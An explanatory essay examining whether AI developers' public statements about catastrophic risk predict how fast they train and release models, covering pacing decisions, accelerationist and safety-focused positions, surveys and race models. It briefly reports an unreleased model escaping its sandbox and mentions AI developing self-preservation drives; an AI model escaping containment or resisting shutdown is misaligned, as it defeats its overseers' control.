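# Do AI developers' stated views on catastrophic risk predict how fast they build?

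## What counts as a stated view, a decision about pace and a prediction?

Leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have warned that such systems could cause mass death or escape human control, but most of those companies have kept building quickly. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the heads of three rivals backed him: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. TechRadar pointed out in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that none of the four named an upcoming model that would be delayed as a result.

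The two facts may contradict each other, or they may be compatible, since a person can want an industry to slow down without promising to slow down alone. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. How one defines building and foreseeing determines whether the delay makes Anthropic a slower builder and whether anyone could have foreseen it from the September essay.

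### Developers and their stated views

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. A model is the program at the core of a product such as a chatbot, and it learns its abilities from data rather than following rules that engineers write. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, xAI makes Grok, and Meta trains large models of its own. Which companies are near enough to count is a matter of judgement. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto saw only Anthropic and OpenAI as dominating progress at the frontier. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Mathur reported that Amodei put the leading American companies a few months apart and Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Because the definition includes companies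 near the frontier, some Chinese developers arguably qualify too.

Catastrophic risk means the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. For the worst outcomes, people in the field often give a number called p(doom), their probability that AI will lead to an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or ruins its future for good. The number is less exact than it looks, because speakers differ on what they count as doom, how many years the estimate covers, and whether they assume that someone builds very powerful AI. Two executives who both say 10 percent may therefore disagree about the risk, and one who says 5 percent may be more worried than one who says 20 percent.

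A stated view is what a developer or its leaders say publicly about catastrophic risk on a known date. The date matters because views change. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 but had since become necessary. The speaker's role also matters. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signature of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is a leader's stated view, while a junior engineer's is evidence of opinion among the staff, who do not set the schedule.

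Many stated views are about what everyone should do together. The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which all players gain from joint restraint but whoever holds back alone loses. Restraint is conditional if a developer will slow down only when rivals do or the law makes everyone do so, and unilateral if it slows down whatever rivals do. A leader who favours only conditional restraint will keep racing if rivals do, and breaks no promise by doing so.

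### The decisions that set the pace

Headlines about a "delay" tend to conflate different decisions. In November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of pretraining, but the summary attached to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described this as a six-week delay to a release, which is a much later stage.

A decision about pace is a choice that changes when a company trains a model, uses it in-house or releases it. The earliest such decision is buying computing power, because training takes large numbers of specialised chips and a company has to find the money for them in advance. *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, in Outlook India, reports that xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Buying chips raises the speed a company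 can reach later but does not determine its actual speed, because the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions.

In pretraining, a model acquires its basic abilities by learning from a very large body of data. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) explains that this is the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Delaying pretraining does not stop research. Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that these would make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

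Developers then continue with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring program marks the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company can halt all or part of this work before it is finished. According to TechRadar, Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, for several weeks in 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

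Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before public release. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

Using a model to help build its successor is a separate choice from letting staff use it for other work. A model that writes code and runs experiments can speed up development of the next model, which can then speed up development of the one after. The full form of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on the capabilities of future ones. Häggström (2026) quotes the rule in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Safety and security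 work is exempt, as Tech Trenches noted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, so staff may use the model for that work from the first day.

Public release is the last stage and the one outsiders can see best. It can be partial, with a company giving a model to only a few chosen customers. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by 30 November. The law Amodei proposes distinguishes similar stages. Mathur reported that it would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let regulators block training, internal deployment or commercial release.

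Suppose a company finishes a model in March and plans to release it in April. Its leaders find that the model is good at breaking into computer systems, so they delay the release by six months, until October. The company's own researchers use the model every day from March onwards, and with its help they finish its successor in November, four months earlier than expected. Someone who worries mainly about criminals using AI would say that the company slowed down, while someone who worries about losing control of ever more capable systems would say that it sped up. Musk made much the same distinction between research and release after his endorsement. Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

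Even people who favour "pacing" mean different things by it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. On that definition, the invented company's six-month hold does not count as pacing, because the capability existed in March. According to *ChatGPT Turns 4* in The Free Press Journal, OpenAI proposed in November that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds. Under such a rule, a company with its safeguards ready would not have to slow down. Amodei wrote that pacing means only taking adequate time to make models safe, not halting training.

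A delay also has to be measured against an expected date, which can come from the company's own plan, its usual interval between models, or its rivals' schedules. Plans are the hardest to check. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. The objection is fair, but Tech Trenches also conceded that Anthropic had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in a share-listing document filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Release dates are easy to compare because they are public, but this also makes them tempting to overuse.

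### Three meanings of "predict"

With views and decisions both on record, one can still ask three different things about the link between them.

In the plainest sense, which compares companies with one another, stated views predict pace if developers whose leaders voice more worry act differently from those whose leaders voice less. Testing this requires cases where developers with different views made the same kind of decision at about the same time. Such evidence is thin because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they differ in wealth, age and products as well as in opinion. The September endorsements made it thinner. When rival chief executives all agree that the industry should slow down, one has to go back to earlier statements or look for finer differences to tell the worried from the unworried. Worry would also predict pace if the worried companies regularly built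 faster than the rest.

A comparison over time tests whether a company acts differently after its view changes. It requires a dated change of view and dated decisions before and after it. Because each company is compared with itself, lasting differences between companies matter less. The order of events is crucial, since a statement made after a decision may explain or advertise it but cannot have predicted it. Dates are easy to get wrong, however. Most headlines put Anthropic's pretraining delay at 30 November. If the October filing referred to the same delay, as Tech Trenches believes, that date is at least five weeks too late for the decision.

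The most demanding test is whether knowing a chief executive's stated view on catastrophic risk helps a forecaster predict delay when she already knows how much money the company has, how close its rivals are and what has recently gone wrong. In symbols, the test is whether P(delay | view, circumstances) differs from P(delay | circumstances), where P means probability and the vertical bar means "given".

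A view can pass the simpler tests and fail this one. Suppose that companies plan 100 releases, 50 of them shortly after a serious accident with an AI system and 50 in quiet times. Leaders voice alarm before 40 of the releases that follow an accident and before 10 of the quiet ones. Companies delay 80 percent of releases after an accident and 20 percent in quiet times, whatever their leaders have said. These invented numbers give the following result:

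| | Leaders voiced alarm | Leaders voiced none |
|---|---|---|
| After an accident | 32 of 40 delayed (80%) | 8 of 10 delayed (80%) |
| In quiet times | 2 of 10 delayed (20%) | 8 of 40 delayed (20%) |
| All releases | 34 of 50 delayed (68%) | 16 of 50 delayed (32%) |

Accidents led leaders to voice alarm and also led to delays. Over all releases, delays were therefore more than twice as common where leaders had voiced alarm, but alarm did not help predict delays when periods with and without accidents were considered separately.

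Evidence that stated views add information therefore has to come from cases where circumstances match and views differ, such as two companies facing the same accident, or from a company whose view changes while little else does. Such cases are rare. Amodei, for example, said he changed his mind because of faster progress and a serious incident at OpenAI, and either could have changed Anthropic's schedule directly. An analyst who holds accidents, money and company structure fixed may also remove some of the influence she is trying to measure. An accident may lead to a delay only because the people in charge take accidents seriously, and a company's money and structure may partly reflect what its founders believed.

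### Prediction and sincerity

A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it, but sincerity doesn't determine whether it predicts what the speaker will do. A chief executive may sincerely fear a catastrophe and still build at full speed because rivals do, so the stated fear is a poor guide to the schedule. Another may have no such fear but promise a delay to please regulators, then keep the promise because breaking it would have serious consequences. In that case, the promise is a good guide to the schedule.

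Reactions to the pacing essays mix these questions. US vice-president JD Vance thought that the companies' requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", which is a doubt about sincerity. Tech Trenches shares that suspicion but believes that Anthropic did change something. Alberto took Amodei's worries at face value, reasoning that one can find flaws in the message without rejecting it. Häggström objected that 14 days is hopelessly short. That is a judgement about whether the decision was right, and it would still apply if Amodei was entirely sincere and kept all his promises.

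Evidence that a developer's stated view is sincere also differs from evidence that the view predicts its pace. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI wrote in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If it did, the pause is some evidence that OpenAI's leaders take the danger seriously, because people seldom give up much over a danger they don't believe in. It is evidence of prediction only if someone could have forecast the pause from their earlier statements.

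## What do “accelerationist” and “safety-focused” mean among AI developers?

Commentators usually sort AI developers by their views with two labels, "accelerationist" and "safety-focused." An accelerationist thinks AI should advance as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. A safety-focused developer thinks catastrophic risk is serious enough to affect how it builds AI, and perhaps how fast. The labels can overlap, since a chief executive who fears a catastrophe but expects a slowdown to make one more likely fits both definitions.

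### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that took shape on Twitter in 2022, did much to popularize the word "accelerationist" in Silicon Valley. When a user calling himself Beff Jezos announced it that May, several people replied asking what it was, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some effective altruists regard AI as a threat to human survival. In diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, Beff recalls that he and some friends started out by "ripping on EAs and AI safety" because they thought such people were trying to control everyone else's lives.

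In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff bases the doctrine on physics. He argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that life is one such arrangement. Intelligence helps living things find more energy, and capitalism does the same on a larger scale, since companies compete and resources flow to the useful ones. Beff then cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that a population's average fitness changes faster the more its members differ in fitness. Beff argues that regulators reduce those differences, and that their models of society are too crude to replace what they suppress. He concludes that people should let markets find the uses of a new technology and should help the process along.

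Beff adds that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. He might therefore call it progress if machines replaced humanity and filled the galaxy, which most people would consider a catastrophe.

A reader commenting under the notes objects with an analogy. Suppose a doctor declines to treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the biology is correct, it gives the doctor no reason to let her die. Likewise, a thermodynamic tendency gives nobody a reason to speed it up. This objection doesn't affect Beff's case for markets, which depends on trial and error working better than planning rather than on the physics. Trial and error often does work better when people can survive the errors, but the dispute is over whether they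 could survive an error in building AI.

### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" and its readers

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought similar ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He argues that technology is the only lasting source of growth, because population and natural resources cannot grow for ever, and that markets spread most of its benefits to people other than the inventors. He also argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and he calls deaths that result from slowing it "a form of murder". He describes a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society and lists "existential risk" among the names it has used. Beff Jezos comes first on his list of patron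 saints.

404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* objects that Andreessen is attacking a straw man, because hardly anyone opposes technology as such. That is fair to much of the text, but his claim that slowing AI causes deaths is a real argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay means one million people die whom AI would have saved, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. On average, the delay saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 8,000. To defend going as fast as possible, Andreessen would need to show that the delay lowers it by less than that, either because the danger is negligible or because waiting does nothing to reduce it. He argues for neither, and gives no estimate of the danger.

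The people who took up e/acc most openly were investors. Andreessen put the label in his social media profile, as did Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Neither runs a frontier developer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has at least used the movement's vocabulary. According to the American outlet The Free Press, he tweeted "you cannot outaccelerate me" in 2022 and defended his approach in December 2023 by saying "You gotta deploy". He signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction between those two remarks.

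The Free Press also quotes one unnamed source who claimed that almost all of the 770 OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman, had the e/acc mindset. But an employee could have signed the threat out of loyalty to Altman or fear for the company's future without accepting e/acc's claims about thermodynamics. The evidence that people at frontier developers borrowed the movement's slogans is stronger than the evidence that they adopted its doctrine.

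### Two public texts of 2023

The safety-focused stance has no single manifesto, but people usually refer to two short texts from 2023. The earlier is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wrote that AI could pose profound risks to society and that nobody was planning for it with the necessary care. The institute lists human cloning and the modification of inherited genes as precedents for restraint.

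The request covered one decision about pace, whether to train larger models. A company could have complied and still released GPT-4 to everyone, used it internally and bought chips for the following year. The limit would also have affected companies unequally, because a developer with weaker models could have kept training until it caught up with OpenAI.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers and nobody from OpenAI among the early signatories. Musk had incorporated xAI earlier that month but did not launch it publicly until July, so he did not yet run a frontier developer when he signed.

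Two months later, Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The 22-word statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, adds that executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, "but notably not Meta".

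The statement contains nothing about the speed of development and gives no probability of catastrophe. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that it did not call for a pause, and recalled that Altman had criticised the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent can sign the statement, as can someone who puts it at 50, and either can then train a larger model without contradicting it. The statement is therefore nearly useless for predicting what its signatories would do. Its organisers wanted to make it widely known that many experts take the danger seriously, and a short text without demands was sensible for that purpose.

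### Five questions in place of two labels

How fast a developer thinks AI should be built depends on at least five separate beliefs: how likely a catastrophe is, whether good work can prevent it, what would be lost by delaying, whether others would build the technology anyway, and who should do the slowing.

Estimates of the risk differ widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites 99 percent from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and, from 2023, less than 1 percent from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Amodei's view lies between theirs. In January 2026 he wrote that disaster was plausible but not inevitable, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in the same essay he criticised "doomerism" for its exaggerated language but judged the world "considerably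 closer to real danger" than in 2023. On the invented figures above, even someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should favour a year's delay if it removes more than one-eightieth of that risk.

Whether delay reduces risk depends on what people can do with the time. People at both extremes have little reason to want a temporary pause. LeCun expects gradual development to leave enough time for countermeasures without one. Yampolskiy believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, which would make a temporary pause futile. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out both arguments from podcast interviews. A temporary pause is worth most to someone who thinks the problem is solvable but unsolved. Amodei reasons this way. Business Standard reported in September 2026 that he thought another year or two could substantially reduce the risk if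 developers used it to improve alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

Delay can also cause more than one kind of harm. Andreessen worries about patients who would die waiting for a cure, whether one company paused or all of them did. When Amodei wrote in January that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, he was worried about losing a lead, and that concern disappears if the autocracies slow down too. A developer who worries mainly about the lead should therefore welcome an international agreement to slow down, while Andreessen would have reason to oppose it.

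One company that stops may change little beyond its own market share if others would build the technology anyway. LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no developer keeps a decisive advantage for long. Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow supports the same conclusion.

A leader who wants a slowdown still has to say whether one company should slow down alone, all companies should agree to slow down, or the law should require them to. According to Business Standard, Hassabis proposed in July 2026 an industry-wide standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators inside individual companies, continues with common standards for American developers and ends with international agreements.

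The table shows where seven people who often feature in this debate stand on the five questions. A dash marks a cell without a dated statement, though the person may still have spoken on the question. "Implied" marks a position inferred from a statement on a closely related topic.

| Leader | How likely is catastrophe? | Can good work prevent it? | What does delay cost? | Would others build it anyway? | Who should slow down? | Sources |
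|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2023: signed the extinction statement. Jan 2026: plausible, not inevitable | Sept 2026: yes, and one or two more years would help substantially | Jan 2026: ground lost to autocracies (implied) | Jan 2026: autocracies would (implied) | 2023, as he recalled in Sept 2026: slowing made little sense. Sept 2026: the industry, then countries by agreement. **Changed** | Center for AI Safety; Semafor; Business Standard |
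| Sam Altman, OpenAI | May 2023: signed the extinction statement | Sept 2026: outside evaluators would help (implied) | — | — | Spring 2023: criticised the pause letter as imprecise. Sept 2026: the industry should "pace the frontier". **Possibly changed** | Center for AI Safety; Fortune; Business Standard |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | May 2023: signed the extinction statement. July 2026: capabilities are outrunning understanding | July 2026: testing before release would help (implied) | — | — | July 2026: the industry, through a standards body, if risks become severe | Center for AI Safety; Business Standard |
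| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2023: signed a letter warning of "profound risks" | July 2026: reviews by rivals before release would help (implied) | — | Sept 2026: research is unlikely to slow (implied) | March 2023: all laboratories should pause training. Sept 2026: companies could hold back releases. **Changed** | Future of Life Institute; Fortune; Business Standard; Outlook India |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | — | — | — | — | — | — |
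| Yann LeCun, **not head of a frontier developer** | 2023: below 1 percent | 2024: yes, through gradual development and countermeasures | — | 2024: breakthroughs spread quickly (implied) | — | Field; Koçak and colleagues |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, **not head of a frontier developer** | — | — | — | — | — | — |

Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the same one-sentence statement in May 2023, so their signatures cannot explain any difference between their companies. The main change afterwards was in their views on who should slow down. Amodei's change is the clearest, but the evidence for his 2023 view is his own recollection three years later, which is weaker than a statement made at the time. Altman's two remarks are compatible, since he could find one proposal for a pause too vague and support a better one. Musk moved from supporting a stop to training larger models to supporting the weaker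 step of holding back their release.

In their answers on who should slow down, none of the leaders commits to doing so regardless of what rivals do. Altman accepted outside evaluators for OpenAI, but that is different from slowing down. A forecaster who knew only that these leaders were "safety-focused" might have expected them to hold back. If she had read their answers on who should act, she would have expected their restraint to depend on rivals and governments, and would have checked what those were doing.

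The rows for Zuckerberg and Huang should stay empty until someone fills them with the two men's own words. Nobody from Meta signed the extinction statement, but that doesn't show Zuckerberg is an accelerationist, because executives decline to sign things for many reasons, including legal advice. LeCun's views are also a poor substitute for Zuckerberg's, because Zuckerberg ran the company. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that many frontier developers train on, so he influences how fast others can build but doesn't decide when any of them releases a model.

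### Do the beliefs form a single scale?

If the five answers always went together, the two labels would lose little information. Two studies are relevant, and Field's tests this more directly. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Only about 18 worked in industry and 10 in AI safety, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

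Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also chose when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The options ran from "never" to "as fast as possible".

Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can switch off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. The first group tended to want general intelligence sooner, so views on danger and speed were related in this sample, as the labels suggest. Those who wanted general intelligence soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn AIs off, compared with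 1.8 among those who would never build it.

These beliefs are only loosely correlated, however. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other (0.25² = 0.0625). Many respondents also agreed with statements from both sides. 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both, a coherent position that neither label fits.

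Respondents from industry, the most relevant group here, were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (average 3.57), but they firmly rejected the claim that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86). A reader of Andreessen's manifesto would expect them to agree with both. Eighteen people are too few for precise comparisons, and volunteers may care more about safety than those who ignored the email. Still, the answers suggest that people who doubt catastrophe aren't necessarily hostile to safety work.

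Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because people who knew fewer concepts from safety research tended to worry less. Causation could equally run the other way, since people who already worry have more reason to read about the subject. Respondents each read one of four short passages about AI, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed.

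Unlike Field, who looked at opinions, Koçak and colleagues looked at arguments. Their study (December 2025, revised September 2026) uses 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series with many guests from AI. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and broke the supporting arguments into five types of premise: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. When a guest left a step unstated, the models filled it in, assuming the argument was meant to be coherent.

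For existential risk, the researchers paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one and looked for the points at which they contradicted each other. They called a disagreement a root if it did not depend on any other. To see what was unusual about these roots, they compared the share of each type with its share of all the premises in the same arguments:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
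|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgements | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements were therefore about what will happen or what causes what. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from one bad failure. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe thus combines several beliefs, and two people could give the same estimate for different reasons. Beff's indifference to biological life is a difference in values, but on this evidence it is not typical of the disagreements in the debate.

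The same guest can also be optimistic about one danger and worried about another. Altman appears in the study as an optimist about employment, confident that AI will destroy some jobs but leave society richer, yet he signed the extinction statement the same year he gave that interview. A single score for "concern about AI" would average these two views and hide the difference between them.

The percentages are limited evidence because one host chose the guests and language models classified the disagreements. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable but doesn't validate the later classification. The analysis of existential risk also compares views about danger, so it provides little information about what would be lost by delaying or who should slow down.

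Neither study measures behaviour. Field asked when humanity should build general intelligence, but not what respondents or their employers had done to hasten or delay it. Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasons guests gave in public, which they caution may differ from the reasons that led guests to their opinions. They did not match any argument to a training run or a release. Neither LeCun nor Yampolskiy sets the schedule for the next frontier model, so knowing why they disagree would not help forecast it.

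## Why might a developer that fears catastrophe still build fast?

A developer that fears a catastrophe but still builds quickly usually defends this by saying that others would build the technology anyway. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that these others could be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China.

### The case for staying at the frontier

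A company that claims to be more careful than its rivals needs more than this to justify racing them. Its full argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI at about the same time whether or not this company takes part.
2. The outcome will be safer with a careful company among the leaders, because its own systems will be safer or because it can influence laws, standards and other companies' habits.
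3. It can do this only from the frontier, and not from some way behind.
4. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit.
5. It will stay careful once it is there.

If all five premises are true, a developer that fears catastrophe should build fast. The more it fears an accident at a careless rival, the stronger its reason to build first, so worry would predict speed. Someone who rejects any one of the premises can share the worry and still conclude that the company should slow down or leave the field.

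The claim that someone will build powerful AI is hard to dispute unless one trusts treaties to prevent it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". Even if he is right, one company's withdrawal could delay the technology, and a delay of a few months may be worthwhile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's figures imply that if all three took one month longer, the chance would fall to about 73 percent. The inputs are illustrations rather than estimates, but anyone who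 thinks the danger is close to that large should care a good deal about when the technology arrives.

The premise that rivals would keep going is also partly circular when several companies rely on it. If three companies each keep going because the other two would, each is right about the others, yet all three could stop if they found a way to agree. The premise is most convincing when applied to rivals who do not share the fear at all.

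A careful company makes the outcome safer only if its precautions work. Someone who thinks, as Yampolskiy does, that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system has little reason to prefer that a careful company win. Competitors may also respond to safety improvements by building faster, which offsets part of the benefit. In one variant of Gan's model, safety research is 25 percent more productive. This would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent.

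A company that fears catastrophe may not need to lead. Legislators consult more than one developer, and a company a few months behind has similar models to study and much the same expertise. Second place also has commercial advantages. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. But a company that falls too far behind may lose the customers and researchers it depends on, and it cannot study dangers that appear first in the most capable models. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, a company would sacrifice little by settling for second place, and a careful one would need a specific reason not to.

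A careful company can also speed up the race by joining it. Suppose its system would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its only rival's system would have a 20 percent chance. If the company joins and has a 50 percent chance of winning, the average risk falls from 20 to 15 percent. But if competition makes both companies hurry and adds more than 5 percentage points to each system's risk, joining raises the average risk above the original 20 percent.

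Adding competitors could raise the risk substantially. In Gan's scenario, two competing developers put 11 percent of their computing power into making models more capable and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. With a third developer, the figures rise to 50 and 75 percent. Gan assumes that the number of developers doesn't change the total danger at any given speed, so the whole increase comes from faster racing. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds instead that players become less reckless as their number grows beyond two. In both models, however, the problem starts when a single developer gains a competitor, so a careful company about to become that competitor would find no reassurance in either.

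A company already at the frontier can argue that leaving would not undo any damage it did by joining, because its researchers and customers would move to its rivals. That may be true, but it supports staying more strongly than it supports the original decision to join.

The company also has to stay careful, and competition can prevent this without changing anyone's mind. In Polborn's model, all players choose the same level of dangerous activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. A careful company would then build as fast as a careless one, even if its leaders still held, and perhaps voiced, their original fears. Real developers behave differently from one another, so this result is too strong to take literally, but it shows why a founder's sincerity is not enough to support the fifth premise.

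### A game between two companies

A simple game illustrates the incentives. Two companies each choose to build fast or slowly. If they choose the same speed, each has a 50 percent chance of winning the race. If only one builds fast, it wins 80 percent of the time. The probability of catastrophe is 20 percent if both build fast, 15 percent if only one does and 5 percent if neither does. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −c to both companies, whoever causes it, so c measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good it is to win.

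Take a company that builds fast against a slow rival. It avoids catastrophe 85 percent of the time and wins 80 percent of those times, which is worth 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. It also has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, which costs it 0.15c. The same calculation gives the other values:

| The company's choice | Rival builds slowly | Rival builds fast |
|---|---|---|
| Build slowly | 0.475 − 0.05c | 0.17 − 0.15c |
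| Build fast | 0.68 − 0.15c | 0.40 − 0.20c |

Against a slow rival, building fast is better if 0.68 − 0.15c > 0.475 − 0.05c, or c < 2.05. Against a fast rival, it is better if 0.40 − 0.20c > 0.17 − 0.15c, or c < 4.6. A company with c below 2.05 should therefore build fast whatever its rival does, and one with c above 4.6 should build slowly whatever its rival does. Between those values, a company does best by matching its rival's speed.

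The following table gives an example of each kind of developer:

| Value of c | Both slow | Both fast | Fast against slow | Slow against fast | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.02 | Always fast |
| 3 | 0.325 | −0.20 | 0.23 | −0.28 | Whatever the rival does |
| 6 | 0.175 | −0.80 | −0.22 | −0.73 | Always slow |

All three developers would put p(doom) at 20 percent if everyone races, 15 percent if one company does and 5 percent if nobody does. A forecaster who knew only these numbers could not tell which of them would slow down. She would also need to know how each weighs a catastrophe against winning, which executives seldom quantify. Because c is a ratio, a developer that thinks extinction would be terrible can still have a low c if it expects great benefits from winning. One reader commenting under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that an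 individual decision-maker might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

The developer with c = 1 is in a prisoner's dilemma, since it does better by racing whether or not its rival races. The developer with c = 3 is in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best choice only if the other player is likely to cooperate too. It should build slowly if it thinks its rival is more than 46 percent likely to do so, and fast if it thinks the chance is lower. A change in what it expects of its rival can therefore make it switch from building slowly to building fast, even if its view of the danger hasn't changed.

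Each company's expectations about its rivals depend on what it thinks they believe. A model from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will favour faster development until countries and companies can use common knowledge of the risks to coordinate. The risks are common knowledge when everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. Public statements of fear could help create that knowledge even if they do not commit anyone to a delay.

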